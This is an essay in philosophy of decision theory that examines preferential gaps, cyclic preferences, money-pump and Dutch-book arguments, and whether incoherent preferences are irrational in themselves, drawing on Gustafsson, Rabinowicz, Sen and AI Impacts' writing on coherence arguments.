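# Incoherent preferences and history-dependent choice: what, if anything, is irrational about them

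## Preferences, gaps, cycles and a two-step trade

Decision theory studies how the preferences, beliefs and choices of an agent (anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person) ought to fit together. The theory lets the agent want almost anything, but it limits which preferences the agent can combine. On the usual view, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has gone wrong somewhere. Philosophers use the term "structural rationality" for the standard that an agent's attitudes should fit together, whatever their content. Preferences that fall short of this standard are incoherent.

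The best-known arguments for the usual view are stories about trade. An agent with incoherent preferences faces a series of offers, called a money pump, and pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance. Most of these arguments rely on the assumption that the options an agent has already turned down should not affect what it chooses now. Some philosophers reject this assumption, and without it at least one of the main arguments fails.

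### Indifference and the preferential gap

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines its preference terms from a single relation, weak preference, which holds when the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, the agent strictly prefers X to Y. If weak preference holds in both directions, the agent is indifferent. If it holds in neither, the agent has a preferential gap. The options can be sure things or lotteries, and a full description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about in it.

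Preferential gaps are most plausible when the options are very different. Jean-Paul Sartre's example was a young man who could stay and care for his mother or leave and fight for his country. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, notes that the attitude can be turbulent, a "tortured ambivalence", though a person can also have it toward an apple and an orange. The parallel notion for value is incommensurability. On one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. A preferential gap is a fact about an agent's attitudes, so an agent could have one whether or not the values themselves can be ranked.

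Indifference and a gap look alike from the outside, because in both cases the agent might pick either option. Gustafsson points out that if we relabelled every indifference of an agent with perfectly orderly preferences as a gap, its conduct would not have to change. The usual way to tell the two apart is to make a small change to one of the options. A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, while a sweetening is certainly better in one such respect and otherwise the same.

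Someone indifferent between two envelopes with ten dollars in each will prefer the fuller one if the other loses a dollar. An agent torn between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album will very likely still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar less or a dollar more. A small souring or sweetening breaks indifference, but a gap can survive it. A large enough change, such as learning that the egg is plastic, will close a gap too, so the test is only whether some small change leaves the agent still without a preference.

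The test assumes that indifference is transitive. Suppose an agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. We infer that the agent has a gap, because if it were indifferent in both comparisons with the album, it would also have to be indifferent between the egg with the dollar and the egg without it. Raleigh argues in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that if we instead assume the agent can always rank two options or call them equal, the same case shows that indifference is not transitive. The objection seems right, but it matters less for what follows than one might expect, because an "indifference" that persists when one option loses a dollar exposes the agent to the same sort of trouble as a gap, as Gustafsson also observes.

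Whether gaps exist depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, which leaves no gaps because the agent always ends up choosing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. A judgment can be missing, so this view allows gaps. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank the options a certain way if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can produce any sum on demand without storing a list of sums. On this account an agent has a gap only if comparing the options would yield no ranking, so merely not having thought about them does not count as a gap.

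An experiment that looks for indifference does not necessarily find gaps. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose from 50 menus of gift cards and tick as many items as they liked. The choices of 100 of them came close to what a consistent ranking would produce, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie. But a person who ticks two cards because they seem equal may leave the same record as someone who ticks two because they can't compare them. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to reduce the value of one card by a pound and see whether people still tick both.

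### The axioms

Five conditions on preferences come up throughout the debate.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y, and Y at least as preferable as Z, then it finds X at least as preferable as Z.
- Acyclicity: the agent's strict preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in its place.
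- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y and some other gamble between them is better.

Acyclicity is the weaker relative of transitivity and follows from it. The last two conditions are less obvious than they look. Plenty of people would take $1 million for sure over an even chance of $3 million, and yet would take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both sides, so these people violate independence. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however tiny, for the sake of the second bar, violates continuity. (The same person probably crosses roads for less.)

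In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out what these conditions amount to when they hold together. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, then there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o).

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. Each side is an expected utility, which is the sum of every possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The converse also holds, so if an agent violates any of the four conditions, no such function fits its preferences. The agent need not calculate anything, because the theorem concerns how an observer could describe its preferences. The utilities are derived from those preferences. For example, if someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok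 above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff.

A single utility function cannot represent preferences with a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The album would need the same number as the egg with ten dollars and the same number as the egg with nine, but the egg with ten dollars must have a larger number than the egg with nine. Theorists who want to allow for gaps often use several utility functions. One puts the album above both versions of the egg, another puts it below both, and all of them put ten dollars above nine. The agent has a settled preference between two options only where all the functions rank them the same way.

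### Cycles are not gaps

Writers use "incoherent" both for cyclic preferences and for preferences with gaps, but these are different conditions. Gustafsson's example of a cycle involves coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference a single lump makes and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same, so the drinker prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, has a sweet tooth, and prefers three. These preferences are cyclic but have no gaps, because the drinker has a firm preference between any two options.

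The agent with the egg and the album, by contrast, has only one strict preference, for ten dollars over nine, and nothing is wrong with that preference. It has no view about how the egg plus either sum compares with the album.

Cycles and gaps differ in practice when all the options are available at once. A natural rule is to choose an option only if you prefer no other available option to it. The coffee drinker cannot follow this rule, because for each cup there is another they prefer. The agent with the gap can choose either the album or the egg with ten dollars, since they prefer no other option to either. More generally, if an agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, any finite menu has at least one option that the rule allows.

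Economists have mostly relaxed one condition at a time. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes one tradition that drops completeness and keeps transitivity, and another, built around regret, that drops transitivity and keeps completeness. It also notes that a theory of agents with both gaps and cycles is possible in principle, and reports that the two appear together in its own data on choice under uncertainty. Real people may well have both, but that is no reason to judge gaps and cycles as if they were the same problem.

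Theorists already treat gaps and cycles differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that rationality does not require complete preferences, because it governs the judgments an agent has and does not require a judgment about everything. Most of them do require that the agent could fill its gaps without breaking any of the other rules. The egg-and-album agent meets this condition, since it could consistently rank the album above both versions of the egg or below both. The coffee drinker has no gap to fill and would have to give up a preference to satisfy transitivity. Some critics of transitivity argue that different features matter in different comparisons (speed between one pair of cars, safety between the next, beauty between the last). That defence of cycles has little in common with the defence of gaps.

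### Four ways through a decision tree

Money pumps unfold over time, so it helps to represent them with decision trees. A decision tree shows the choices and chance events an agent may meet, in order, with the outcome at the end of each path. By convention, squares mark choices and circles mark chance events.

The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. He first chooses whether to have the crew tie him to the mast. If he sails free, he will choose again when he hears the song, between staying on the island for good and carrying on home. Before setting out, he would most like to sail free and get home, then to get home tied up and humiliated, and least of all to stay on the island. But he knows that once he hears the song, he will want to stay.

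A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever face. A myopic Ulysses sees no reason to be tied up, so he sails unbound and stays on the island. A naive agent considers every path through the decision tree, picks one of the best, and starts along it without asking whether it will later leave that path. A naive Ulysses also sails unbound and stays. Because the two agents often act alike, some writers treat them as one approach, but Gustafsson distinguishes them.

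In backward induction, which many authors call sophisticated choice, the agent predicts its last choice, uses that prediction to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the present. Ulysses predicts that he will stay with the Sirens if he is free to, so he has himself tied to the mast. Lastly, a resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan. A resolute Ulysses would sail untied and hold his course while the Sirens sang.

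He is an awkward example of resoluteness, because the song changes what he wants, and defenders of resolute choice usually have in mind agents whose preferences stay the same throughout. Even with such agents, the idea has an obvious difficulty. If an agent prefers, all things considered, to abandon the plan, it is hard to say in what sense it would be rational to continue with it.

### The egg and the album

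Suppose an agent owns the Fabergé egg and has $10, which we call A. A dealer has tracked down the agent's lost wedding album, B. The egg with only $9 is A−, a souring of A. The agent prefers A to A−. It has a gap between A and B, and losing a dollar does not remove that gap, so the agent also has a gap between A− and B. These preferences stay the same throughout.

The dealer explains at the start that there will be up to two offers. The first is to trade the album for the agent's egg and $10. If the agent accepts, the dealer will then offer to give back the egg and $9 in return for the album.

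| First offer | Second offer | The agent ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | A: egg and $10 |
| Accept | Refuse | B: album |
| Accept | Accept | A−: egg and $9 |

The agent does not prefer A to B at the first offer, or B to A− at the second, so neither trade goes against its preferences. If it makes both trades, it has the egg back but one dollar less than it started with, a loss it could have avoided by making neither trade. Gustafsson calls this set-up the Single-Souring Money Pump.

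The loss depends on the gap, because an agent with complete and transitive preferences would refuse at least one of the two trades. An agent indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−, so it would turn down the second offer. An agent who preferred the album to the egg and $10 would keep the album once it had it, and one with the reverse preference would never give up the egg.

What happens to the agent with the gap depends on how it chooses. A myopic agent may well make both trades. A naive agent first compares A, B and A−, and rules out A− because it prefers A. It may then trade for the album. Once it has the album, A is no longer available and it prefers none of the remaining options to A−, so it may take A− after all. An agent using backward induction needs to predict its second choice before making the first, but it can't do so from preferences with a gap. It knows only that trading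 would leave it with the album or with A−. A resolute agent can plan to trade for the album and refuse the second trade, and then follow through. This doesn't require it to act against a preference, since it never preferred A− to the album.

The agent's preferences permit the loss but do not require it, which makes this a non-forcing money pump. In a forcing money pump, the agent's preferences would require every losing step. The difference matters to the dealer, who may end up having only swapped an album for an egg and ten dollars. It may also affect how harshly one should judge the agent. Philosophers who agree that the pair of trades is a mistake still disagree about which trade is irrational.

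Suppose the agent has made the first trade and now turns down the second. A gap permits it to refuse, but suppose it gives this reason: "I could have had the egg and ten dollars, so I won't settle for the egg and nine." A second agent has the same preferences but never owned the egg. A relative has just given it the album, and the dealer offers it the same egg and $9. Both agents have the same options, but only the first has this reason to refuse. A choice is history-dependent if it varies with options given up in the past, or with chance events that did not happen, even though the options now open are the same.

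A policy of refusing on those grounds would save the first agent its dollar, but many decision theorists think the policy is mistaken. Gustafsson regards the lost chance of A as a sunk cost by then, and thinks the agent should choose only by its preference between the two options it still has, the album and A−.

Two questions remain. First, what is bad about having such preferences if the agent has no preference against any step they allow? Second, when the dealer makes the second offer, why should the agent disregard the egg and ten dollars it just gave up?

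## What a sure loss shows about cyclic preferences

The usual objection to incoherent preferences is that they can make an agent pay for nothing. This objection is most persuasive against cyclic preferences, because an agent who has them actively wants to take each step that leads to the loss.

### Mr. S. and the department head

In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) introduced a Mr. S., to whom a "cynical department head" offers a choice of three jobs: full professor on $5,000 (A), associate professor on $5,500 (B) or assistant professor on $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than an extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

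The department head offers him the associate professorship in place of the assistant one for a small consideration, and Mr. S. hands over $25. Another $25 gets him the full professorship. He is walking away, well satisfied, when the head calls him back. It turns out that Mr. S. would rather have the assistant professorship than the full one, and the head can arrange that too, at a price. (In Gustafsson's retelling the department head is a dean and the bribes are $20.)

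Before telling this story, Davidson and colleagues had already objected that Mr. S., like the coffee drinker, cannot choose rationally when all three options are open. That would be a fault even if he never lost any money. The money pump strengthens the objection because it also works on someone who has a sensible rule for choosing among all three.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, separates the pump argument's claim that a trader can exploit people with cyclic preferences from its claim that being exploitable shows those preferences to be irrational. For years critics mostly attacked the first claim. Their reply to the 1955 story, that Mr. S. should have foreseen the exploitation, was a good one.

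The story proves nothing unless Mr. S. can foresee the loss. If the head knows what he will offer next and Mr. S. doesn't, Mr. S. loses money through ignorance, which can happen to anyone. So suppose Mr. S. knows the whole series of offers in advance. He starts with A. The head will offer him C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, where A− is the full professorship less a $25 bribe. Mr. S. prefers A− to B, since he would pay more than $25 to have A rather than B. He also prefers C to A−.

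Using backward induction, Mr. S. predicts that he would accept the third trade. Accepting the second would therefore leave him with A−, while refusing it would leave him with C, so he would refuse it. Accepting the first trade would then leave him with C, which he prefers to his current job, A, so he makes that one trade and pays nothing.

### The pump that charges first

Foresight protects Mr. S. here because a refusal ends the dealings. Rabinowicz's version has three rounds and a persistent exploiter. If Mr. S. turns down an offer, the head repeats it in the next round. In the last round, Mr. S. will accept any trade offered, since he prefers what it gets him and no further trades follow. In each earlier round, his only choice is whether to end up one step further along the cycle, and he always prefers the next step. He therefore trades three times and ends up with A−.

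The weak point is what Mr. S. should expect of himself after a mistake. If he had refused the first trade, he would have done something that backward induction forbids, and he might then doubt that he would choose rationally in the later rounds. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, presses this objection. (Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of wrongly denying that the problem arises, but the denial was about the simple pump, where it is correct.)

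*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the difficulty with the Upfront Money Pump, which reverses the order of the offers. Mr. S. again starts with A, and he prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C and C to A. The head first offers him A− for A, which means paying $25 for nothing. If he refuses, the head offers B for A, and if he refuses again, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the dealings, and refusing all three leaves him with A and all his money. Mr. S. can reason by backward induction from the last offer to the first.

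| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses | His choice | Already refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accept | A− and B |
| Second | B | C, as he would accept the third offer | Accept | A− |
| First | A− | B, as he would accept the second offer | Accept | Nothing |

He pays the $25 straight away, and he could have kept the same job for free.

The last column matters most. At the third offer, Mr. S. compares C only with A, ignoring the fact that he has already turned down B, which he prefers to C. At the second offer, he compares B only with what would follow a refusal, ignoring the fact that he has turned down A−, which he prefers to B. At the first offer, he has not yet turned anything down. But he pays because of what he predicts he would do at the second offer, and that prediction depends on the one about the third. Both predictions assume that he would ignore what he had already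 refused.

Suppose that he did take notice, and never accepted anything he liked less than something he had already turned down. He would refuse B because he had refused A−, refuse C because he had refused B, and keep A without paying. There is a price, though, which the agent with the egg and the album did not have to pay: Mr. S. would have to turn down C for A when he strictly prefers C. (A resolute Mr. S. who planned at the outset to keep A would have to do the same.)

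Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can defend the payment without assuming that Mr. S. would trust himself after a blunder. They assume only that he stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at every point he can reach without choosing irrationally. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. He would then face the second offer with his self-trust intact. If it were rational to refuse that one too, he would take C at the third offer. He could foresee this, so in refusing B he would be choosing C over B, against his preference. Refusing the second offer is therefore irrational, and he would accept B. He could foresee that as well, so in refusing the first offer he would be choosing B over A−, again against his preference. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational.

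The proof addresses the worry about self-trust but doesn't change how refused options are treated. Each use of "against his preference" compares only the options Mr. S. can still get.

The exploiter can extract any sum if the cycle is robust enough. Suppose that Mr. S. would still prefer each option to the next one in the cycle if it cost him one cent more, however much he was already paying. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz then describe a series of just over a hundred million offers, with the price falling by one cent each time, from A at $1,000,000.02 to C at one cent. Mr. S. accepts the first offer. Probably nobody's preferences about jobs or coffee are this robust, but Gustafsson doesn't need them to be, because any payment for something one could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

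Dougherty describes a money pump that doesn't depend on predictions about future rationality. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much she has, she prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla plus a little money, a pint of chocolate to a pint of strawberry, and a pint of vanilla to a pint of chocolate. A vendor offers to trade her a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. She prefers the result of making each trade, whatever she does about the other two. So she makes all three, and ends up with the same three pints and less money.

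This neatly avoids backward induction, but it covers fewer cases. It doesn't apply to someone whose cycle disappears once she has two pints in the freezer, or to Mr. S., who can hold only one job at a time. It also requires that Jones's decisions don't influence one another. If refusing the first trade would lead her to refuse the others, she should refuse it. Dougherty suggests ruling this out by supposing that her preferences stay fixed and that she bases each choice solely on them, which excludes a Jones who lets her earlier refusals count.

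### From the payment to the preferences

So some money pumps work even on people with foresight, provided their choices depend only on what they can still get. Gustafsson uses two principles to get from this to the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational.

According to the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. More precisely, suppose an agent knows what decisions it faces and has exactly one plan that amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers. It is then irrational for the agent to follow another plan that would leave it with a souring of what it would have by walking away, if it prefers the unsoured version.

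Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, if having some combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every possible situation. The idea behind it is that there is "no rational luck", meaning that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet.

At the first offer, backward induction requires Mr. S. to pay and Unexploitability forbids it. His preferences force him to violate one of these requirements, so by Preferential Invulnerability they were irrational even before he entered the department head's office.

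One could object that paying was sensible, since Mr. S. can't make his later self refuse B, and he prefers A− to B. Gustafsson agrees that the choice seems rational given the preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cycle is the reason Mr. S. can't count on himself to keep A. This seems right, but it means that the payment is a symptom of the problem with his preferences. Refusing to pay at the first offer wouldn't solve that problem, because the same preferences would then lead him to take B.

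Rabinowicz, who devised the pump with the persistent exploiter, still doubts that a sure loss proves irrationality. His best case is about beliefs. Suppose you fear that by tomorrow a brainwashing will have made you too sceptical about some claim. You think there is a one-in-five chance that tomorrow you will give the claim a probability of one half, and that if you do, its true chances will be three in four. A bookmaker sells you two bets today at prices you consider fair:

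- For 1 unit, you get 5 if your probability does drop to one half.
- For 15 units, you get 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if your probability doesn't drop.

If your probability drops, the bookmaker buys the second bet back for 10, which will then seem fair to you. You gain 4 on the first bet and lose 5 on the second. If your probability doesn't drop, you lose the 1 unit you paid for the first bet, so you are down 1 unit either way. Foresight doesn't help if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer regardless and adds a tiny reward for each bet you take. You face this sure loss even though there is nothing wrong with distrusting a brainwashed version of yourself.

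The comparison with cycles is weaker than it looks, as Rabinowicz partly concedes. The person who fears brainwashing, like Ulysses, expects to get worse, while Mr. S. expects to stay as he is. Rabinowicz also describes a married couple with common property. Of three things they could own, the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can swap x for y with the wife, y for z with the husband and z for x with the wife again, taking a fee each time, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences. The spouses want different things, but Mr. S. has the same preferences at every offer and knows what he did before, so disagreement can't explain his loss. This counts against the suggestion that a person at different times is like such a couple, and that poor coordination is no more a failure of rationality in one case than in the other.

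A more practical objection is that hardly anyone meets a trader like this. Gustafsson replies that his argument was never about what is likely to happen, and that cyclic preferences might even have good effects on the whole. He adds that competition between exploiters would drive the price down, but the victims would still be paying somebody. His reply relies entirely on Preferential Invulnerability, which is attractive only if one already thinks that the pump reveals something about the preferences. Contradictory beliefs are still contradictory even if nobody ever questions you about them. The rarity of exploiters is irrelevant if cyclic preferences are defective in the same way, but it matters a great deal if the only thing wrong with them is that people lose money by having them.

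Mr. S. could also change his mind. Once he sees the head's plan, he could stop preferring C to A and keep his $25. Gustafsson takes this as a concession, because an agent who has to drop the cycle to avoid the loss has not defended the cycle. That answer is convincing, but neither it nor anything else in the pump provides a reason to drop one of the three preferences rather than another.

The argument also requires that the agent be willing to give something up for the option he prefers. If Mr. S. preferred A to B but would give up nothing to get A, the head could not extract anything from him. Gustafsson rules this out with a separate requirement that if you prefer one option to another, you also prefer some souring of it, meaning a worse version, to the other. What you give up need not be money, and he sees nothing irrational in giving money away if you don't prefer having more of it.

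Finally, the pump has to be possible, and for some cycles it may not be. Gustafsson takes an example from the philosopher John Broome. You prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But you prefer mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options, since staying would be cowardly. These preferences aren't cyclic, because staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. If you also prefer mountaineering to that second outcome, your preferences are cyclic. But nobody can offer you a choice between the two, since mountaineering would then be an alternative to staying at home.

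Gustafsson's solution is to describe the outcome as staying at home without being a coward, which somebody could offer you alongside mountaineering. He defends this description by claiming that you may rationally care about cowardice but not about which alternative you had. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what people may care about, and an argument about whether preferences fit together, whatever their content, was not supposed to need such a claim.

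### Does the loser have a reason to change?

A person can have good reasons for each preference and still end up with a cycle. In Rabinowicz's example, passers-by can save time by crossing a lawn. Each crossing does no visible damage, so one more always seems better than one fewer. But enough crossings ruin the lawn, and that is worse than none at all. Perhaps such preferences are well-grounded, and being exploitable is just an unfortunate consequence. Davidson and colleagues had already answered that the reasons for each comparison may be good, but could never be good enough to justify accepting the whole set of preferences. A sure loss doesn't establish that by itself. It gives the person grounds to suspect that something is wrong with the set, without identifying a bad reason in it.

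AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Katja Grace, raises a deeper doubt. Suppose Mr. S. has gone round the cycle and is $25 poorer. From outside, this is a pure loss, but he considered each exchange that led to it an improvement. According to his own preferences, the loss is equivalent to a set of good trades, so it is unclear why he should take it as a reason to reform those preferences when he could just as well conclude that losing $25 is good.

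Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, can swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without minding either swap. Taken together, these attitudes imply that $1 and $2 are worth the same to them, and so is anything else they would trade for an apple. If so many things have the same value to them, they seem to have no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

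One reply is that observers, rather than the people with cyclic preferences, do the adding up. Mr. S. would have to reason by transitivity, which his preferences violate, to conclude that A− is at least as good as A because a chain of improvements leads from A to A−. He directly prefers A to A−, so he does mind losing the $25. As Grace herself has noted, it is also hard to find people who decide that they don't care about anything when they discover a small inconsistency in their prices.

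The Upfront Money Pump also helps here, because it has no series of pleasing trades to set against the loss. Mr. S. hands over $25 and receives nothing. Only his own next choice, made with the preferences he has now, would have left him with B. So if he says that protection from B was worth the money, he means that it was worth paying to protect himself from that choice.

Neither reply gives him enough reason to change his preferences. Giving up the preference for C over A would protect him from this pump, but he would then sometimes keep A where he would now rather have C. He may currently consider that worse than losing $25. The rarity of exploiters does matter here. AI Impacts lists, among the conditions for an agent to change, a realistic chance of a large enough loss and the ability to detect the problem and alter its own preferences. An agent might meet none of these conditions and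 still be irrational in Gustafsson's sense.

People would probably stop the pump long before they changed their preferences. After a few rounds, most of us would compare what we have now with what we had three trades ago, notice that we are worse off in one respect and better off in none, and refuse to go on. Refusing is sensible and seems to be the natural answer to Grace, since it gives the loss a weight that no single trade has. But it relies on comparing the present offer with something already given up, and backward induction in the Upfront Money Pump leaves that comparison out.

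With the same preferences and the same foresight, Mr. S. lost $25 when the head made his offers in one order and got a job he preferred when the order was different. The loss does show that he can't keep A for free in every series of offers if each of his preferences holds by some margin and he chooses only by what he can still get. An agent whose preferences merely had gaps would not be forced into this loss, so gaps need a separate argument. It is still open whether the fault lies in the cycle or in disregarding B when the head offers C, since correcting either one would have saved him the $25.

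## Whether incoherence is a fault in itself

Suppose the department head retires before making any offers, and Mr. S. stays a full professor for the rest of his career. He still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but nobody takes advantage of this and he never loses any money. Or suppose the head makes the offers, but Mr. S. has resolved in advance to keep A and does so. The owner of the egg can be just as lucky if the dealer never finds the wedding album. Is anything still wrong with these people?

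If incoherence is bad only because of the losses it can cause, people who never suffer those losses have at most run a risk. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), many philosophers think that a money pump only reveals an irrationality that was already there. They need to explain what that irrationality is, and whether the owner of the egg has it too.

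### Valuing the same thing twice

One answer was first developed for beliefs. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.41. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 41 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.01 and gets back $1, because exactly one ticket will pay. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

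Frank Ramsey described this kind of trap in 1926. He found it absurd that such a person's choices depend on how the options are presented. She would laugh at an offer to pay $1.01 for a dollar, but she accepts the same deal when it is split into two tickets. Brian Skyrms later read Ramsey's bookmaker as a dramatic device that makes a deeper inconsistency easy to see. David Lewis took a similar view in a passage quoted in Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014). Lewis wrote that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that you can refuse to do business with any you meet. For him, the bettor is irrational, even if perfectly safe, because she has two contradictory opinions about the value of a single transaction.

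Applied to Mr. S., the argument goes like this:

1. He would pay $25 for each of three swaps: B for C, A for B, and C for A.
2. So he values each swap at $25 or more.
3. Together the swaps leave him with the job he started with, so he values no change at all at $75 or more.
4. He also values no change at nothing, since he would not pay $75 to keep a job he already has.
5. It is irrational to value the same thing in two ways, whether or not anyone exploits it.

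If this argument works, Mr. S. was at fault even though the head retired. Its weak point is that it adds up the values of the separate swaps. Mr. S. might value each swap at $25 when he considers it alone and still value the round trip at nothing. Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986.

Still, Mr. S. and the bettor need a reason to deny that the values can be added together, and it is hard to see what that reason could be. If Mr. S. cares only about rank and salary, it seems a swap should be worth just as much to him when it is one of three. The bettor cares only about money, and either ticket pays the same whether or not she holds the other.

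The owner of the egg has no inconsistency to explain, because someone with a preferential gap has not set a price on the album. If the owner had been indifferent, they would have given the album two different prices. As it is, they have set only one price, which is for the dollar.

Gustafsson proposed in 2013 dropping the trades and relying on the older objection that Mr. S. can't choose rationally among all three jobs. Levy replies that this assumes Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs also hold when all three jobs are available. Someone might prefer C to A when those are the only options but not when B is also available, and could then happily choose A. The reply works for the traveller who minds looking cowardly only when mountaineering is an option. It works less well for Mr. S., because adding an associate professorship doesn't change the rank or salary of the other two jobs.

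### The last apple

Amartya Sen raised a more general difficulty in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Two choices can't contradict each other the way two statements can, because choosing something doesn't assert that anything is true. Choices can conflict only in relation to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or manners, so we can't call a pattern of choice inconsistent until we know what the person is trying to do.

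In Sen's example, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket, though she would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices break a standard condition, that if you would choose something from a menu, you would still choose it after some of the other options were removed. But her behaviour isn't odd once we know that she doesn't like to take the last apple.

We could redescribe her options, as with the traveller's fear of cowardice, so that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. But Levy repeats a warning that if we may do this whenever we like, every apparent cycle disappears and a ban on cycles forbids nothing. We can't tell from the choices alone when to do it.

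Sen seems to be right about choices. This doesn't clear Mr. S., though, because we already know what he wants.

The essay *Rational choice* takes the appeal to aims further and ends by defending some cycles. It counts your choices as irrational if any series of decisions could lead you to an outcome you would have refused in a straight choice among everything possible at the start, and it holds that you can then see for yourself what is wrong with them. Suppose that between any two amounts of wine you always take the larger, but that out of all the amounts on offer you want exactly one glass. At a party where the host offers one glass and then a second, you will end up with none or two, so you fail the test even though your preferences between pairs are perfectly orderly.

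Suppose someone would accept one more volt of pain for $2, but not two more volts for $4. Their preferences are cyclic: they prefer two volts and $4 to one volt and $2, one volt and $2 to no deal, and no deal to two volts and $4. But suppose they would be content with either deal if offered all three outcomes at once. If someone then offers them a volt for $2 twice in a row, they end up with two volts and $4, which they would have accepted at the start. So they can dismiss the complaint that they prefer no deal.

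This defence only covers people who, given three options in a circle, would be content with at least two of them. Suppose Mr. S. would accept only A when choosing directly among the three jobs. Someone could instead have him choose first between two shortlists, A with C and B with C. He would take C from the first and B from the second, so he could never get A. Even if he would be content with two of the jobs, he would have to give up backward induction in cases like the Upfront Money Pump, where it leads him to pay.

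The owner of the egg passes the test, provided they turn down the dealer's first offer. Their choices follow the same pattern as a moral view that *Rational choice* discusses, and few people would call that view incoherent. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building, and you can save one or both, but in either case the building will crush your arms. On this view, you may stay outside or save both children, but you may not go in and save only one. If you could save only one, you would be free to go in or stay outside.

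The essay addresses only one aspect of rationality, whether we could argue someone out of their choices. This standard is narrow, because being impossible to persuade is not usually a sign of good sense. It also applies only to what people would choose, and the lucky Mr. S. may have a problem that never affects his choices.

### Inside and outside

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes how an agent looks from how it is. She was responding to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that just twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to everything else. So it seems that nothing an agent does can show it to be incoherent.

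Grace replies that an observer's ability to find a coherent description doesn't make the agent coherent. Suppose an automated assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that you will only use the gym in the evenings. You now pay $6 for no more than you had for $5. The assistant is incoherent if it in fact wants you to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these aims differently in different comparisons. This is so even if an observer could explain its choices by supposing that it wanted exactly this series of purchases, or that it likes agreeing to things.

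She also describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the street, but one would expect the second to move eventually.

The Mr. S. whose department head has retired behaves just like a man who enjoys being a full professor. So does the Mr. S. who sticks to his plan, although he would rather have C each time he turns it down for A. If preferences are nothing more than the choices people actually make, neither man's preferences are cyclic, and there is no incoherence to evaluate. The question of whether incoherence is a fault in itself arises only if a preference is something more, such as a judgment, or at least a disposition that can exist without being triggered.

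The quarrelling couple is more like a gap in preferences than a cycle, since neither outing is better according to both partners. Grace is probably right that such conflicts tend to push people towards a resolution. But people can have gaps without feeling torn, so if inner conflict is the fault, only some people with gaps have it.

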